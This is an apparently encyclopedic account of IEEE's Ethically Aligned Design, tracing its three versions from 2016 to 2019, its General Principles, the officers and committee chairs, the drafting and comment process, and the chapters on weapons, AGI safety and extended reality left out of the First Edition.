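# Committee chairs and editors of IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design, 2016 to 2019

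## What was Ethically Aligned Design, and who led the project?

*Ethically Aligned Design* is a book-length set of recommendations to engineers, companies, educators and governments on the ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics. Volunteer committees wrote it under the IEEE Standards Association, which released a first public draft (Version 1) in December 2016, a second (Version 2) in December 2017 and the final text (the First Edition) in March 2019. All three versions hold that people should judge these systems by what they do for human well-being as well as by whether they work or raise output. *Ethically Aligned Design* takes its notion of well-being from Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, roughly "flourishing".

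### IEEE and the start of the Global Initiative

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional organisation for engineers in electronics, computing and related fields. It had over 420,000 members in more than 160 countries when the First Edition of its *Ethically Aligned Design* came out. Its Standards Association develops technical standards, such as Wi-Fi, that let different companies' equipment work together. In a 2016 blog post also titled *Ethically Aligned Design*, the roboticist Alan Winfield welcomed the project partly because of IEEE's international reach, since nearly all earlier efforts of this kind had been national.

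The Association ran the project as a programme under Industry Connections, its framework for the stage before standards work. In these programmes, organisations and individuals meet to develop ideas about a new technology. The documents they publish at this stage are not standards, but some of their ideas later become proposals for standards.

Discussions began in late 2015, according to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides by Adam Newman (2017), a senior director of the IEEE Standards Association. John C. Havens, who became the project's executive director, described its origins in a 2020 podcast interview, Radical AI's *Ethically Aligned Design & Applied AI Ethics with John C. Havens*. While writing articles on AI for the news site Mashable, Havens kept asking people where to find the field's code of ethics, and they kept quoting Isaac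 Asimov's laws of robotics, which come from science fiction. IEEE then invited him to speak at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, and he later pitched the organisation the idea of writing a code. By his account, Konstantinos Karachalios, the Standards Association's managing director, was already thinking about the question and decided to create a document.

In the First Edition, IEEE also credited Eileen M. Lach, its general counsel during the first two versions, as "a strong catalyst" for the Initiative. The two accounts are compatible, since an outsider brought a proposal and at least two senior people inside IEEE wanted something like it.

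The IEEE Standards Association announced the programme in April 2016 as the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems, which anyone could join. The name changed twice, and from Version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design* on it was the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. Standards University's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development* gives the Initiative's purpose as getting past both fear of these technologies and uncritical admiration of them. In a background note issued with Version 2, IEEE described the Initiative's two main outputs as *Ethically Aligned Design* and proposals for new standards, which became the P7000 series.

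Participants first met in person in The Hague at the end of August 2016, around the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They held most other meetings by phone, on what Winfield called "a very demanding timetable". Version 1 came out on 13 December, about eight months after the project's launch.

### The three versions

| Version | Released | Chapters | Contributors, by IEEE's count | General Principles |
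|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 13 December 2016 | 8 | over 100 | 4 |
| Version 2 | December 2017 | 13 | over 250 | 5 |
| First Edition | March 2019 | 10, plus an opening framework chapter | over 1,000 | 8 |

A different committee wrote each chapter of Version 1 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). The eight chapters covered general principles, embedding values in machines, methods for ethical research and design, the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, personal data, autonomous weapons, economic and humanitarian issues, and law. Version 2 kept these subjects and added affective computing (systems that deal in human emotion), classical ethics, policy, mixed reality and well-being. The First Edition has no chapters on weapons, AGI or mixed reality, and it replaces the economic and humanitarian chapter with one on sustainable development. Its opening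 chapter, "From Principles to Practice", maps the other ten onto a common framework.

The contributor figures are imprecise. IEEE's *Executive Summary* of Version 2 gives "more than 250 experts" on one page and "several hundred participants" on another. For the First Edition, IEEE gave a figure of more than a thousand, but Havens spoke of over 700 people across three drafts when Economic.bg interviewed him for *From professional actor to AI missionary* (2023). IEEE may have started counting the members of its P7000 working groups, which would explain part of the increase. In 2017 it had listed those members separately and put them at more than 400. None of these totals shows how many people wrote text.

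Version 1 used the term "AI/AS", for artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. The committees changed this in Version 2 to "A/IS", for autonomous and intelligent systems, and IEEE explained in the First Edition that it preferred to avoid "the vague term 'AI'". For practical purposes, the First Edition treats a system as intelligent if it uses algorithms and data to tackle complex problems and can improve by evaluating its earlier decisions. It treats a system as autonomous, within a given domain, if the system can still do its task when the environment changes.

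The project also changed its mission statement. In 2016 the aim was to educate and empower every "technologist". A year later, the project replaced that word with "stakeholder" and expanded the definition to include governments.

### How an entry worked

Each entry in both drafts has an issue, some background, one or more candidate recommendations and usually a list of further reading. "Candidate" meant that the proposal was still open to comment. Havens told Radical AI that this format goes back to the meeting in The Hague, where a colleague, apparently the computer scientist Francesca Rossi, suggested talking about "issues" instead of "concerns". The experts in each area were to write down the problems they would raise with one another over coffee at a conference. They then added a recommendation, even if it was only to keep talking.

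The entry on transparency in Version 1 is typical. Its issue is how to ensure that AI/AS are transparent. In the background section, the committee called a system transparent if people can find out how and why it reached a given decision. It then said that users need transparency to trust the system, certifiers to check it, accident investigators to trace what went wrong, and courts to weigh evidence. It added that the wider public needs some transparency before it will have confidence in technologies such as driverless cars.

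The candidate recommendation was to develop standards with measurable, testable levels of transparency, and IEEE gave examples of what these might require. A care robot could have a "why-did-you-do-that button" that makes it explain its last action. A certification agency would see the underlying algorithms and how the makers had verified them. The machine would store its sensor data and internal states securely for investigators, like a flight recorder. By the time Version 1 appeared, IEEE had approved a standards project on this subject, P7001.

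### From four General Principles to eight

The General Principles are the document's most general statements, and the committees meant them to apply to every kind of system, from a driverless car to a chatbot. Version 1 had four: human benefit, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness. Version 2 had five. Human rights, which had been the main content of "human benefit", became the name of the first principle, and well-being became a principle of its own. Responsibility turned into accountability, and education and awareness narrowed to awareness of misuse. The First Edition added data agency, effectiveness and competence. In the order that IEEE gave them, the final eight are:

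1. **Human Rights.** Those who create and operate A/IS respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
2. **Well-being.** Creators take increased human well-being as a primary measure of success.
3. **Data Agency.** People can access their data, share it securely and keep control over their identity.
4. **Effectiveness.** Creators and operators provide evidence that a system works and is fit for its purpose.
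5. **Transparency.** It should always be possible to discover the basis of a particular decision.
6. **Accountability.** A system provides an unambiguous rationale for all the decisions it makes.
7. **Awareness of Misuse.** Creators guard against all potential misuses and risks of a system in operation.
8. **Competence.** Creators specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation requires, and operators adhere to it.

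Two of the three added principles, effectiveness and competence, place duties on the people who run a system as well as on those who build it. The wording also became stricter. Version 1 framed its principles as questions, while seven of the final eight use "shall", the word standards writers reserve for requirements, and the eighth, transparency, uses "should".

### The three officers

Three people led the Initiative as officers of its Executive Committee through all three versions. The biographies in Version 1 give their posts as of December 2016.

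Raja Chatila, the chair, was a roboticist and a director of research at the CNRS, France's national research centre. He headed the Institute of Intelligent Systems and Robotics at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris. His research covered robot navigation, motion planning and learning, and human-robot interaction. He had been president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society in 2014 and 2015, and he sat on a French commission on the ethics of digital research.

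Kay Firth-Butterfield, the vice chair, was a barrister and part-time judge in the United Kingdom who had worked as a mediator and a professor of law. In the United States she was executive director of AI Austin, a Texas organisation, and an adjunct professor of law. She had co-founded a consortium on AI law and policy at the University of Texas, where she taught. The Initiative planned to hold its June 2017 meeting at the university's Strauss Center.

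Havens, the executive director, had the least conventional background. He was a professional actor in New York for about 15 years, then an executive vice president at a public relations firm, and he founded The Happathon Project, a non-profit that used technology and positive psychology to promote well-being. By 2016 he was a journalist and had written two books on technology and happiness, *Hacking Happiness* and *Heartificial Intelligence*. He had therefore worked on well-being before it became a theme of *Ethically Aligned Design*, though he does not claim in his own account to have introduced it.

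As chair, Chatila headed the Executive Committee, whose job at the launch was to give the whole Initiative "strategic guidance". Havens ran the project from day to day. He told Radical AI that his role was to help and drive the work strategically and to herd "smart cats". Winfield, who co-chaired the General Principles committee, doubted that Version 1 would have happened without Havens's energy. The sources contain less detail about the vice chair's role. All three officers also co-chaired committees on particular subjects, so they shaped individual chapters as well as the whole document.

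### The Executive Committee and the Standards Association

Besides the officers, the Executive Committee had twelve members in December 2016 and fourteen at each of the later versions. Seven served throughout:

- Greg Adamson, president of the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology in 2016
- Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology
- Raj Madhavan, founder of a humanitarian robotics company
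- Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the safety of AI
- AJung Moon, co-founder of the Open Roboethics initiative
- Monique Morrow of the network company Cisco
- Francesca Rossi, a professor at the University of Padova then on leave at IBM

Most of the turnover came in the first year. Stephen L. Diamond of EMC Corporation, Eva Schulz-Kamm of the chip maker NXP and Yu Yuan, who ran a think tank and a technology company, had left by Version 2. Danit Gal, Malavika Jayaram, Sven Koenig, Hagit Messer Yaron and Winfield had joined. Between Version 2 and the First Edition, Ronald C. Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and Philip Hall, who worked on IEEE's government relations in the United States, left, and Karen Bartleson and Lach joined. Bartleson and Lach also chaired the Editing Committee. The three members who left in the first year all had company posts,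 but Morrow and Rossi, who also came from industry, stayed.

The Initiative depended on Karachalios, although he held no office in it. He had trained as an engineer in nuclear reactor safety and worked at the European Patent Office before joining IEEE, according to Carnegie Council's *Konstantinos Karachalios*. He spoke for the Association at the launch, and the Initiative thanked him in both Version 2 and the First Edition for his "leadership and constant support".

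The Initiative continued after it finished *Ethically Aligned Design*. In 2023 its Executive Committee agreed on a renewed programme. The IEEE Standards Association's *The IEEE Global Initiative 2.0 on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* describes the programme as extending the earlier work to generative AI.

### What the document was, formally

Havens had pitched a code of ethics, and the launch announcement promised that several committees would offer language for codes of conduct, but the published drafts disclaim any such role. Version 1 states that it is neither a code of conduct nor a professional code of ethics, since engineers already had those, and a notice in capitals adds that it is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". It was also not a position or policy statement, and IEEE called it a working reference tool. Both drafts warn that committee members might not have reached final agreement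 on the content, so a name in a committee list proves only that the person was a member.

The First Edition dropped the word "candidate" from its recommendations, but it came out of the same Industry Connections process. IEEE stated in that edition that the views were the authors' and did not necessarily reflect IEEE's official position or the view of every listed contributor.

Ethically Aligned Design did have one form of official backing. The Board of Governors, the highest governing body of the Standards Association, passed a resolution endorsing the First Edition and offering it to businesses, governments and the public "for consideration and guidance". The resolution, which IEEE printed in the First Edition in 2019, also thanked the Initiative's leaders and members and commended a process that had reached "extraordinary consensus" in less than three years. According to the resolution,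 the text was still in final editing when the board endorsed it. The endorsement did not make the recommendations IEEE policy or require anyone to follow them.

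## Who chaired the committees, and how did this change?

Most of the thematic committees, each responsible for one subject in *Ethically Aligned Design*, had two co-chairs. Version 1 listed twelve of these committees. Four of them (affective computing, classical ethics, policy and mixed reality) had no chapter in that version and were to supply text for the Initiative's meeting in June 2017. A thirteenth committee, on well-being, existed by Version 2. IEEE printed the chairs' names in a membership list at the back of Version 1 and in the acknowledgements of the two later versions.

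| Committee | Version 1 (2016) | Version 2 (2017) | First Edition (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Principles | Kay Firth-Butterfield, Alan Winfield | Alan Winfield, Mark Halverson | Mark Halverson, Peet van Biljon |
| Embedding Values | AJung Moon, Francesca Rossi | Francesca Rossi, Bertram F. Malle | Francesca Rossi, Bertram F. Malle |
| Methodologies | Raja Chatila, Sarah Spiekermann, Corinne Cath; founding co-chair John C. Havens | Raja Chatila, Corinne Cath | Raja Chatila, Corinne Cath |
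| AGI and ASI safety | Malo Bourgon, Richard Mallah | Malo Bourgon, Richard Mallah | Malo Bourgon, Richard Mallah |
| Personal Data | Michelle Finneran Dennedy, John C. Havens; founding co-chair Eva Schulz-Kamm | Katryna Dow, John C. Havens | Katryna Dow, John C. Havens |
| Autonomous Weapons | Richard Mallah | Peter Asaro | Peter Asaro |
| Economics/Humanitarian Issues, later Sustainable Development | Raj Madhavan | Kay Firth-Butterfield, Raj Madhavan | Elizabeth Gibbons |
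| Law | Kay Firth-Butterfield, Derek Jinks | Kay Firth-Butterfield, Derek Jinks | Nicolas Economou, John Casey |
| Affective Computing | Ronald C. Arkin, Joanna J. Bryson | Ronald C. Arkin, Joanna J. Bryson | John Sullins, Joanna J. Bryson |
| Classical Ethics | No chair on the list | Jared Bielby | Jared Bielby; Soraj Hongladarom (in the chapter's list only) |
| EPIC, later Policy | David A. Bray, Michael Krigsman | Kay Firth-Butterfield, Philip Hall | Peter Brooks, Mina Hannah |
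| Mixed Reality, later Extended Reality | Monique Morrow, Jay Iorio | Monique Morrow, Jay Iorio | Monique Morrow, Jay Iorio |
| Well-being | No committee yet | Laura Musikanski, John C. Havens | Laura Musikanski, John C. Havens |

Not counting Hongladarom and Schulz-Kamm, 33 people chaired a thematic committee in at least one version. Nine of them chaired one in all three versions: Bourgon, Bryson, Cath, Chatila, Havens, Iorio, Mallah, Morrow and Rossi.

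### What each committee covered

Several committees changed their names, and two of those also changed their subject. The remits below follow IEEE's descriptions in Version 1 and the chapters in the First Edition.

- General Principles: the principles themselves, and the conditions for public acceptance.
- Embedding Values into Autonomous Intelligent Systems: how to identify the norms of the community where a system will work, build them in, and evaluate the result.
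- Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design: how to bring ethics into engineering degrees, company practice and the design process. The 2019 chapter has "Methods" in its title instead.
- Safety and Beneficence of AGI and ASI: how to keep AI safe and beneficial as it approaches or passes human ability.
- Personal Data and Individual Access Control: people's access to data about themselves and their control over its use. The last three words became "Individual Agency" in the First Edition.
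- Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems: human control over such weapons, and accountability for what they do.
- Economics/Humanitarian Issues: the effects of automation on jobs, and how to spread its benefits. As Sustainable Development, the committee took the United Nations' seventeen development goals as its guide and looked at poorer countries alongside rich ones.
- Law: legal questions about design and use, such as who is liable for harm.
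- Affective Computing: systems that sense, model or display emotion, and people's attachment to them.
- Classical Ethics: what older traditions, among them Aristotle's, Kant's, Buddhism, Confucianism and Ubuntu, imply for these systems.
- Policy: what governments should do about A/IS. In Version 1 this was the EPIC committee, for "Effective Policymaking for Innovative Communities", and its remit included the use of AI in making policy.
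- Mixed Reality: what happens to identity and individual rights as virtual and physical worlds merge. It became Extended Reality in the First Edition.
- Well-being: how designers can measure a system's effect on people's lives, beyond profit and gross domestic product.

### Gaps and discrepancies in the lists

Version 1 lists no chair for the Classical Ethics committee. Bielby's name comes first among its fifteen members, but the title beside his name, "Co-chair, International Center for Information Ethics", refers to his post at that centre. He was chair of the committee by Version 2.

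The Classical Ethics committee was already on the membership list in December 2016, though its chapter first appeared in Version 2. IEEE was therefore wrong to call the committee "new" in Version 2, when it included the committee among the steps it had taken since readers found Version 1 too "Western".

Each thematic chapter of the First Edition ends with a list of contributors. These lists agree with the acknowledgements on the current chairs of General Principles, Well-being, Affective Computing, Personal Data, Methods and Sustainable Development. For Classical Ethics, IEEE added Soraj Hongladarom, president of the Philosophy and Religion Society of Thailand, as co-chair. Some names also differ. Corinne Cath in the acknowledgements is Corinne Cath-Speth in the chapter lists, and the acknowledgements spell the Policy co-chair's name "Mina Hannah", with a final "h".

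The titles for past chairs are less reliable. The First Edition lists Winfield as "Founding Chair" of General Principles and omits Firth-Butterfield from that committee's list, though the two were co-chairs in Version 1. It also lists Firth-Butterfield as a "Founding Co-Chair" of Sustainable Development along with Madhavan, but Version 1 lists Madhavan as the only chair and doesn't include Firth-Butterfield on the committee at all. She had become co-chair by Version 2, so "founding" may mean "early".

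The 2019 chairs for weapons, AGI safety and extended reality, which have no First Edition chapter, appear only in the acknowledgements.

### Where the chairs worked

Universities and public research centres supplied the largest group, at least thirteen of the 33. These are the chairs' main posts according to the lists that IEEE printed in 2016 and IEEE printed in 2019:

- Universities and public research centres: Ronald C. Arkin (Georgia Tech), Peter Asaro (The New School), Joanna J. Bryson (University of Bath), Corinne Cath (a doctoral student at Oxford), Raja Chatila (CNRS), Elizabeth Gibbons (Harvard), Derek Jinks (University of Texas), Bertram F. Malle (Brown University), AJung Moon (a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia), Francesca Rossi (University of Padova), Sarah Spiekermann (Vienna University of Economics and Business), John Sullins (Sonoma State University) and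 Alan Winfield (University of the West of England).
- Companies: Jared Bielby (Netizen Consulting), Michelle Finneran Dennedy and Monique Morrow (Cisco), Katryna Dow (Meeco), Nicolas Economou (H5), Philip Hall (RelmaTech), Mark Halverson (Precision Autonomy), Michael Krigsman (an industry analyst and host of CXOTALK), Raj Madhavan (Humanitarian Robotics Technologies) and Peet van Biljon (BMNP Strategies).
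- Advocacy and research groups: Malo Bourgon (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Peter Brooks (Institute for Defense Analyses), Kay Firth-Butterfield (AI Austin), Richard Mallah (Future of Life Institute) and Laura Musikanski (Happiness Alliance).
- IEEE: John C. Havens and Jay Iorio (director of innovation at the Standards Association).
- Government: David A. Bray, chief information officer of the US Federal Communications Commission.

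The grouping is rough because many chairs held more than one post. Mallah also ran advanced analytics at a software company, Cambridge Semantics, and Cath worked for the campaign group Article 19. Five of the ten in the company group led firms they had founded or co-founded. IEEE noted in Version 2 that a member's affiliation did not imply the institution's endorsement.

Several chairs had already published on their committee's subject, and the First Edition cites some of that work. Winfield and two colleagues had proposed an "ethical robot" that uses an internal model to weigh the consequences of its actions. Malle, a psychologist, had co-written work on networks of social and moral norms in humans and robots. In its First Edition chapter, his committee likewise tells designers to start from the norms of a particular community.

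The affective computing chapter, overseen by Bryson and Sullins, shows the clearest match between a chair's own work and a recommendation. Bryson co-wrote a 2017 article on the legal status of "synthetic persons". The chapter recommends that A/IS on the market should not be persons in law, and it lists her article as further reading. Sullins, a philosopher, had written an article on the ethics of building robots for love and sex. The chapter cites it in a note but leaves intimate robots out of its scope.

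Other chairs brought practical or institutional experience. Version 1 credited Dennedy, Cisco's chief privacy officer, with *The Privacy Engineer's Manifesto* and Spiekermann with a book on ethical innovation in information technology. Rossi studied computational methods for representing preferences and making collective choices, and co-chaired the ethics committee of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Moon's Open Roboethics initiative explored which decisions people are willing to leave to robots. Madhavan had founded a humanitarian technology group in IEEE's robotics society.

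Bourgon's institute, like Mallah's, was concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Their committee had six members, the fewest of the twelve subject committees in Version 1, while Embedding Values had 25. Economou, who took over the Law committee by 2019, had chaired the law committee of the Global Governance of AI Roundtable.

Expertise did not always determine who chaired which committee. Arkin had written *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* and had given expert testimony on autonomous systems to the United Nations, the Red Cross and the Pentagon. Yet he co-chaired the Affective Computing committee and was not on the weapons committee in Version 1.

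### Which committees changed leaders

Only two committees kept the same chairs in all three versions. Bourgon and Mallah led the one on AGI safety, and Morrow and Iorio led the one on mixed reality. Neither committee has a chapter in the First Edition.

Five committees had none of their 2016 chairs left by 2019:

- General Principles changed one chair at a time. Halverson replaced Firth-Butterfield in Version 2, and van Biljon replaced Winfield in the First Edition.
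- Law kept Firth-Butterfield and Jinks for two versions and then changed both.
- Policy had a new pair every time.
- Autonomous Weapons passed from Mallah to Asaro by Version 2, while Mallah stayed on as co-chair of AGI safety.
- Sustainable Development passed from Firth-Butterfield and Madhavan to Gibbons in the First Edition.

Fourteen people became thematic chairs after Version 1, and nine of them were already on its 2016 membership list. Eight of the nine became chairs of committees they had already sat on: Asaro, Bielby, Brooks, Dow, Hall, Halverson, Malle and Sullins. The ninth, Gibbons, moved from General Principles. The other five, Musikanski, van Biljon, Economou, Casey and Hannah, were not on the list. This looks more like ordinary succession among volunteers than a change of direction, at least outside Law.

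Law is the only committee where two people from outside the 2016 membership replaced both chairs at once. Its chapter also grew more than any other, from six pages in Version 1 to 71 in the First Edition, where it was more than twice as long as the next longest chapter. The whole document roughly doubled in length. The new chairs may well have contributed a lot to the chapter's growth, but page counts cannot show who wrote the extra text or when.

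### Officers who also chaired committees

Firth-Butterfield's withdrawal accounts for much of the turnover before the First Edition. For Version 1 she led the Drafting Committee, which worked on the text as a whole, and co-chaired General Principles and Law. For Version 2 IEEE listed her as a chair of four committees: Economics/Humanitarian Issues, Law, Policy and Drafting. In 2019 she chaired none, though she was still the Initiative's vice chair. By then IEEE listed her main post as head of AI and machine learning projects at the World Economic Forum, and the new job may be why she no longer chaired committees.

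Her co-chairs on the three thematic committees, Madhavan, Jinks and Hall, had also left those positions. Five of the seven newcomers among the 2019 chairs replaced her and these three co-chairs.

The other two officers kept their committees. Chatila co-chaired Methodologies in every version. Havens co-chaired Personal Data in every version and Well-being from Version 2 on, and he had also been a founding co-chair of Methodologies. He had already written about both well-being and personal data, and the subtitle of his *Hacking Happiness* begins "Why Your Personal Data Counts".

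Over time, however, the Executive Committee became less directly involved in the chapters. Nine of the 19 thematic chairs in Version 1 were officers or members of the committee, as were ten of the 21 in Version 2, but only five of the 22 in the First Edition were: Chatila, Havens, Mallah, Morrow and Rossi. Mallah and Morrow led committees whose chapters did not appear.

### Supporting committees

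Other committees served the whole project and had no chapter of their own. Their number and purpose changed more than those of the thematic committees. In 2016 they mostly helped the authors by tracking existing standards, surveying the field and clarifying terms. Later ones also dealt with people outside the project. For example, according to Version 2, the Outreach Committee was to find and include work on the ethics of A/IS by women, people of colour and students.

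| Supporting committee | Version 1 | Version 2 | First Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, then Editing | Kay Firth-Butterfield | Kay Firth-Butterfield, Deven Desai | Karen Bartleson, Eileen M. Lach |
| Standards | Alan Winfield | – | – |
| Ecosystem Mapping | Stephanie Wander | – | – |
| "Lexonomy" (shared terms) | Mark Halverson | – | – |
| Glossary | – | Sara M. Jordan | Sara M. Jordan |
| Industry | – | Virginia Dignum, Malavika Jayaram | – |
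| Communications | – | Leanne Seeto, Mark Halverson | Leanne Seeto, Mark Halverson |
| Outreach | – | Danit Gal | Maya Zuckerman, Ali Muzaffar |
| High School | – | – | Tess Posner |
| Global Coordination | – | – | Victoria Wang, Arisa Ema, Pavel Gotovtsev |

IEEE listed Winfield as "Co-Chair" of the Standards Committee in Version 1 but marked no second chair. Jordan, a public administration scholar at Virginia Tech, also appears in the project's documents as Sara Mattingly-Jordan. Seeto and Halverson, who ran Communications together, both worked at Precision Autonomy.

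By 2019 IEEE classed the glossary as one of four projects that the Initiative had inspired. Of the other three, Hagit Messer chaired a university consortium, Lisa Morgan directed an online community, and Meeri Haataja chaired a programme to certify systems on ethical grounds, with Ali Hessami as vice chair.

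## How was the text drafted and edited, and why were three chapters left out?

The committees wrote *Ethically Aligned Design* in three rounds. In each of the first two, they drafted their chapters and IEEE published them with a Request for Input, a public call for comments. The third round ended in a final review, which three of the thirteen chapters in Version 2 had not completed when the First Edition came out. In 2016 IEEE expected the work to take two to three years, and it took about that long.

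| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | Launch of the Global Initiative |
| End of August 2016 | First meeting in person, in The Hague |
| 13 December 2016 | Version 1 and its Request for Input |
| 6 March 2017 | Deadline for comments on Version 1 |
| 5–6 June 2017 | Planned meeting in Austin, Texas |
| December 2017 | Version 2 and its Request for Input |
| 7 May 2018 | Deadline for comments on Version 2 |
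| March 2019 | First Edition, without three of the chapters |
| May 2020 | Extended reality chapter |

### Version 1 and the first comments

The committees shared the format that came out of the meeting in The Hague, but each filled it in separately, so Version 1 is uneven. The first General Principle is "Human Rights" in the summary and "Human Benefit" in the chapter. The publication notice still has the placeholder "Month 20xx" instead of a date.

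Kay Firth-Butterfield's Drafting Committee worked on the whole text. Eileen M. Lach, then IEEE's general counsel and chief compliance officer, also read all of Version 1, and IEEE thanked her for affirming the importance of the Initiative's work. She held the same job when she reviewed Version 2. Given her legal role, her review was presumably a legal check as well as a show of support.

Readers had until 6 March 2017 to email comments, and IEEE promised to publish them by 10 April. The committees and other participants were to meet at the University of Texas at Austin eight weeks after that date to consider the comments for Version 2. IEEE aimed to release Version 2 in the autumn, and it came out in December.

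The comments came to more than 200 pages. One complaint was that the draft was too "Western". In Version 1, IEEE had already admitted that most members came from North America and Europe. The Personal Data committee had described its own views as largely Western, because they put the individual ahead of data as a shared resource. The Economics/Humanitarian committee had listed the need for more members from developing countries as a separate issue.

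The main response in the text was Version 2's Classical Ethics chapter, although its committee had already planned in 2016 to go beyond Western ethics. By 2019 there was also a Global Coordination committee. The First Edition named Shinto, the Chinese School of Mo and the African tradition of Ubuntu alongside Aristotle and Kant in its introduction, though Aristotle's *eudaimonia* was still the stated goal.

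It is hard to tell how much the membership changed. The board's 2019 resolution mentions contributors from six continents to the two drafts, but the members in 2016 already came from "all but one continent", which may also mean six.

### Version 2 and the second comments

For Version 2, Deven Desai joined Firth-Butterfield at the head of the Drafting Committee. Desai taught law and ethics at Georgia Tech's business school and had been on the Law committee in 2016. They had to handle five new chapters and revisions to the original eight. IEEE described the recommendations in this version as "the informed opinions of Committee members".

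Version 2 lists 7 May 2018 as the deadline for comments. Computerworld's *IEEE launches ethical design guide for AI developers* gave it as March, so IEEE may have extended it. The comments on Version 2 came to more than 300 pages.

IEEE published the responses as they arrived, changing only the font and spacing. The contents list in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* has 73 entries, including ones from the chip maker Intel, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the free-expression group Article 19. Sixteen are from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia, perhaps written as coursework. Some respondents were close to the project. Oliver Bendel had been on the Classical Ethics committee in 2016, and Article 19 employed Corinne Cath, who co-chaired Methodologies. The page totals are therefore a poor measure of how widely outsiders read the drafts.

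Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and human resources for 27 years, noted that IEEE had sought more global input after Version 1. She wanted it to also include more professions, such as economists, anthropologists and other social scientists. She argued that a single page of questions would change behaviour more than a full report, but the First Edition has nearly 300 pages.

Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, worried about self-regulation. He listed banking, carmaking, pharmaceuticals and tobacco among the industries where it had failed, and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased checks by third parties. Rivoire disagreed. She thought governance was about empowering individuals and wanted no more "surveillance". In Version 1, the Methodologies committee had taken a position closer to Nippoldt's, proposing an independent international body to oversee whether products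 met ethical criteria.

Emil P. Vlad, an engineer, sent eighteen numbered comments in his first submission. His most radical proposal was that makers should keep A/IS as ethically neutral as possible and let users load their own values as settings. He compared A/IS to a knife, which can do good or harm depending on who holds it. His proposal would shift much of the responsibility from makers to users, and it conflicts with the premise that designers should build in ethical considerations. The First Edition kept the Embedding Values committee's approach, which starts from a community's norms.

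One of Vlad's smaller points fits the final text better. He objected that the entry on misuse barely mentioned safety, which he took to cover unintentional misuse, while security covered intentional misuse. The final version of that principle covers risks as well as misuses, though the committee may have had other reasons for the wording. IEEE warned that it did not necessarily incorporate every comment.

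### Editing and final review

IEEE wrote in Version 2 that members would vote on each recommendation for the final text and that the chapters would be arranged by theme.

The First Edition keeps the themes mainly in its executive summary, where IEEE grouped the subjects under "Ethical Foundations", "Areas of Impact" and "Implementation". The chapters are in a different order, and all but the opening framework chapter still correspond to the committees.

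It is unclear whether the votes took place. IEEE's account of the process in the First Edition mentions vetting "within the global community" and building consensus, but not votes. Unless a record of the votes exists elsewhere, nobody can tell how much support any single recommendation had. The board's praise for "extraordinary consensus" applies to the process as a whole.

Karen Bartleson, IEEE's president in 2017, and Lach led the Editing Committee for the First Edition. Lach was no longer general counsel by then, but she knew the text's history from her earlier reviews. Stephen Welby, IEEE's executive director and chief operating officer, also supported the process. IEEE's senior leadership seems to have been more closely involved in this last stage than in the earlier drafting. Of the four people who led the Drafting and Editing Committees over the three versions, Firth-Butterfield, Desai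 and Lach had legal backgrounds.

According to IEEE, reviewers checked whether the chapters were consistent with one another, how mature each one was, and whether it agreed with IEEE's policy statements. They also considered neutrality, because IEEE wanted to remain credible in areas where it was likely to become active later. IEEE did not name the reviewers in this account. After the review, it felt able to speak of recommendations "without any further restriction", although it still expected to publish future editions.

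Sara M. Jordan's committee developed the glossary alongside the chapters. A shared vocabulary mattered because engineers, lawyers and philosophers were writing for readers in many countries. Vlad, for instance, asked the editors to replace the phrase "Evergreen in nature", since many IEEE members are not native English speakers. IEEE published the glossary separately and listed it, along with three appendices to the well-being chapter, among the First Edition's key references.

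### IEEE's explanation for the missing chapters

In the acknowledgements of the First Edition in March 2019, IEEE said it could not include the chapters on autonomous weapons, extended reality, and the safety of AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence) "for timing reasons". It thanked the committees' chairs and described their work as ongoing. The chapters could still appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or other IEEE publications once they had passed review and IEEE had accepted them.

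IEEE did not connect this explanation with the review criteria. It described the criteria in a different part of the document without naming any chapter that had failed them, and it gave the same reason for all three omissions. It would therefore be a guess to link the omissions to the criteria, even for a subject as political as weapons.

### What the weapons committee had recommended

One of the eleven issues in Version 1's weapons chapter is the lack of agreed definitions, which the committee said people often cited as a reason not to move towards international control. The committee proposed that "autonomy" in a weapon should mean the delegation of decisions to a machine, judged separately for each function. For example, a weapon might search for targets by itself but need a person to choose which one to attack. Autonomy in this sense need not be more complicated than what people already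 delegate to a chess program.

The committee also found "in the loop", the usual phrase for human involvement, too vague. If a weapon system prompts an operator for permission to fire and the operator agrees several minutes later, the situation may have changed by then, so the permission may no longer be valid.

The committee's central demand was "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It considered it unethical to design weapons beyond such control if their makers expected them to kill people or be used offensively, and it wanted to ban autonomous weapons that operate without this control. A commander would have to be present and aware of circumstances on the ground, and could then deploy only semi-autonomous weapons or defensive ones aimed at equipment.

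The committee argued that autonomous weapons could cause mass destruction if a few people can manage a very large number of them. It also argued that when autonomous weapons on opposing sides react to each other, a conflict could escalate faster than any human can follow. It compared this to a "flash crash", a sudden market collapse like the one in 2010.

It also proposed practical safeguards:

- markings on the weapon and in its software that identify who deployed it
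- tamper-proof storage for the signals that authorise its use
- limits on ammunition, and "circuit breakers" to slow escalation
- professional codes of conduct that cover what members build as well as how they behave

The committee had nine members in 2016. Besides Richard Mallah, the chair, they were:

- Peter Asaro, who later became chair
- Ryan Gariepy, co-founder of the robot maker Clearpath
- Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research
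- Heather Roff of Oxford and Arizona State University
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley
- Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems
- Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield
- Catherine Tessier of the French research centre ONERA

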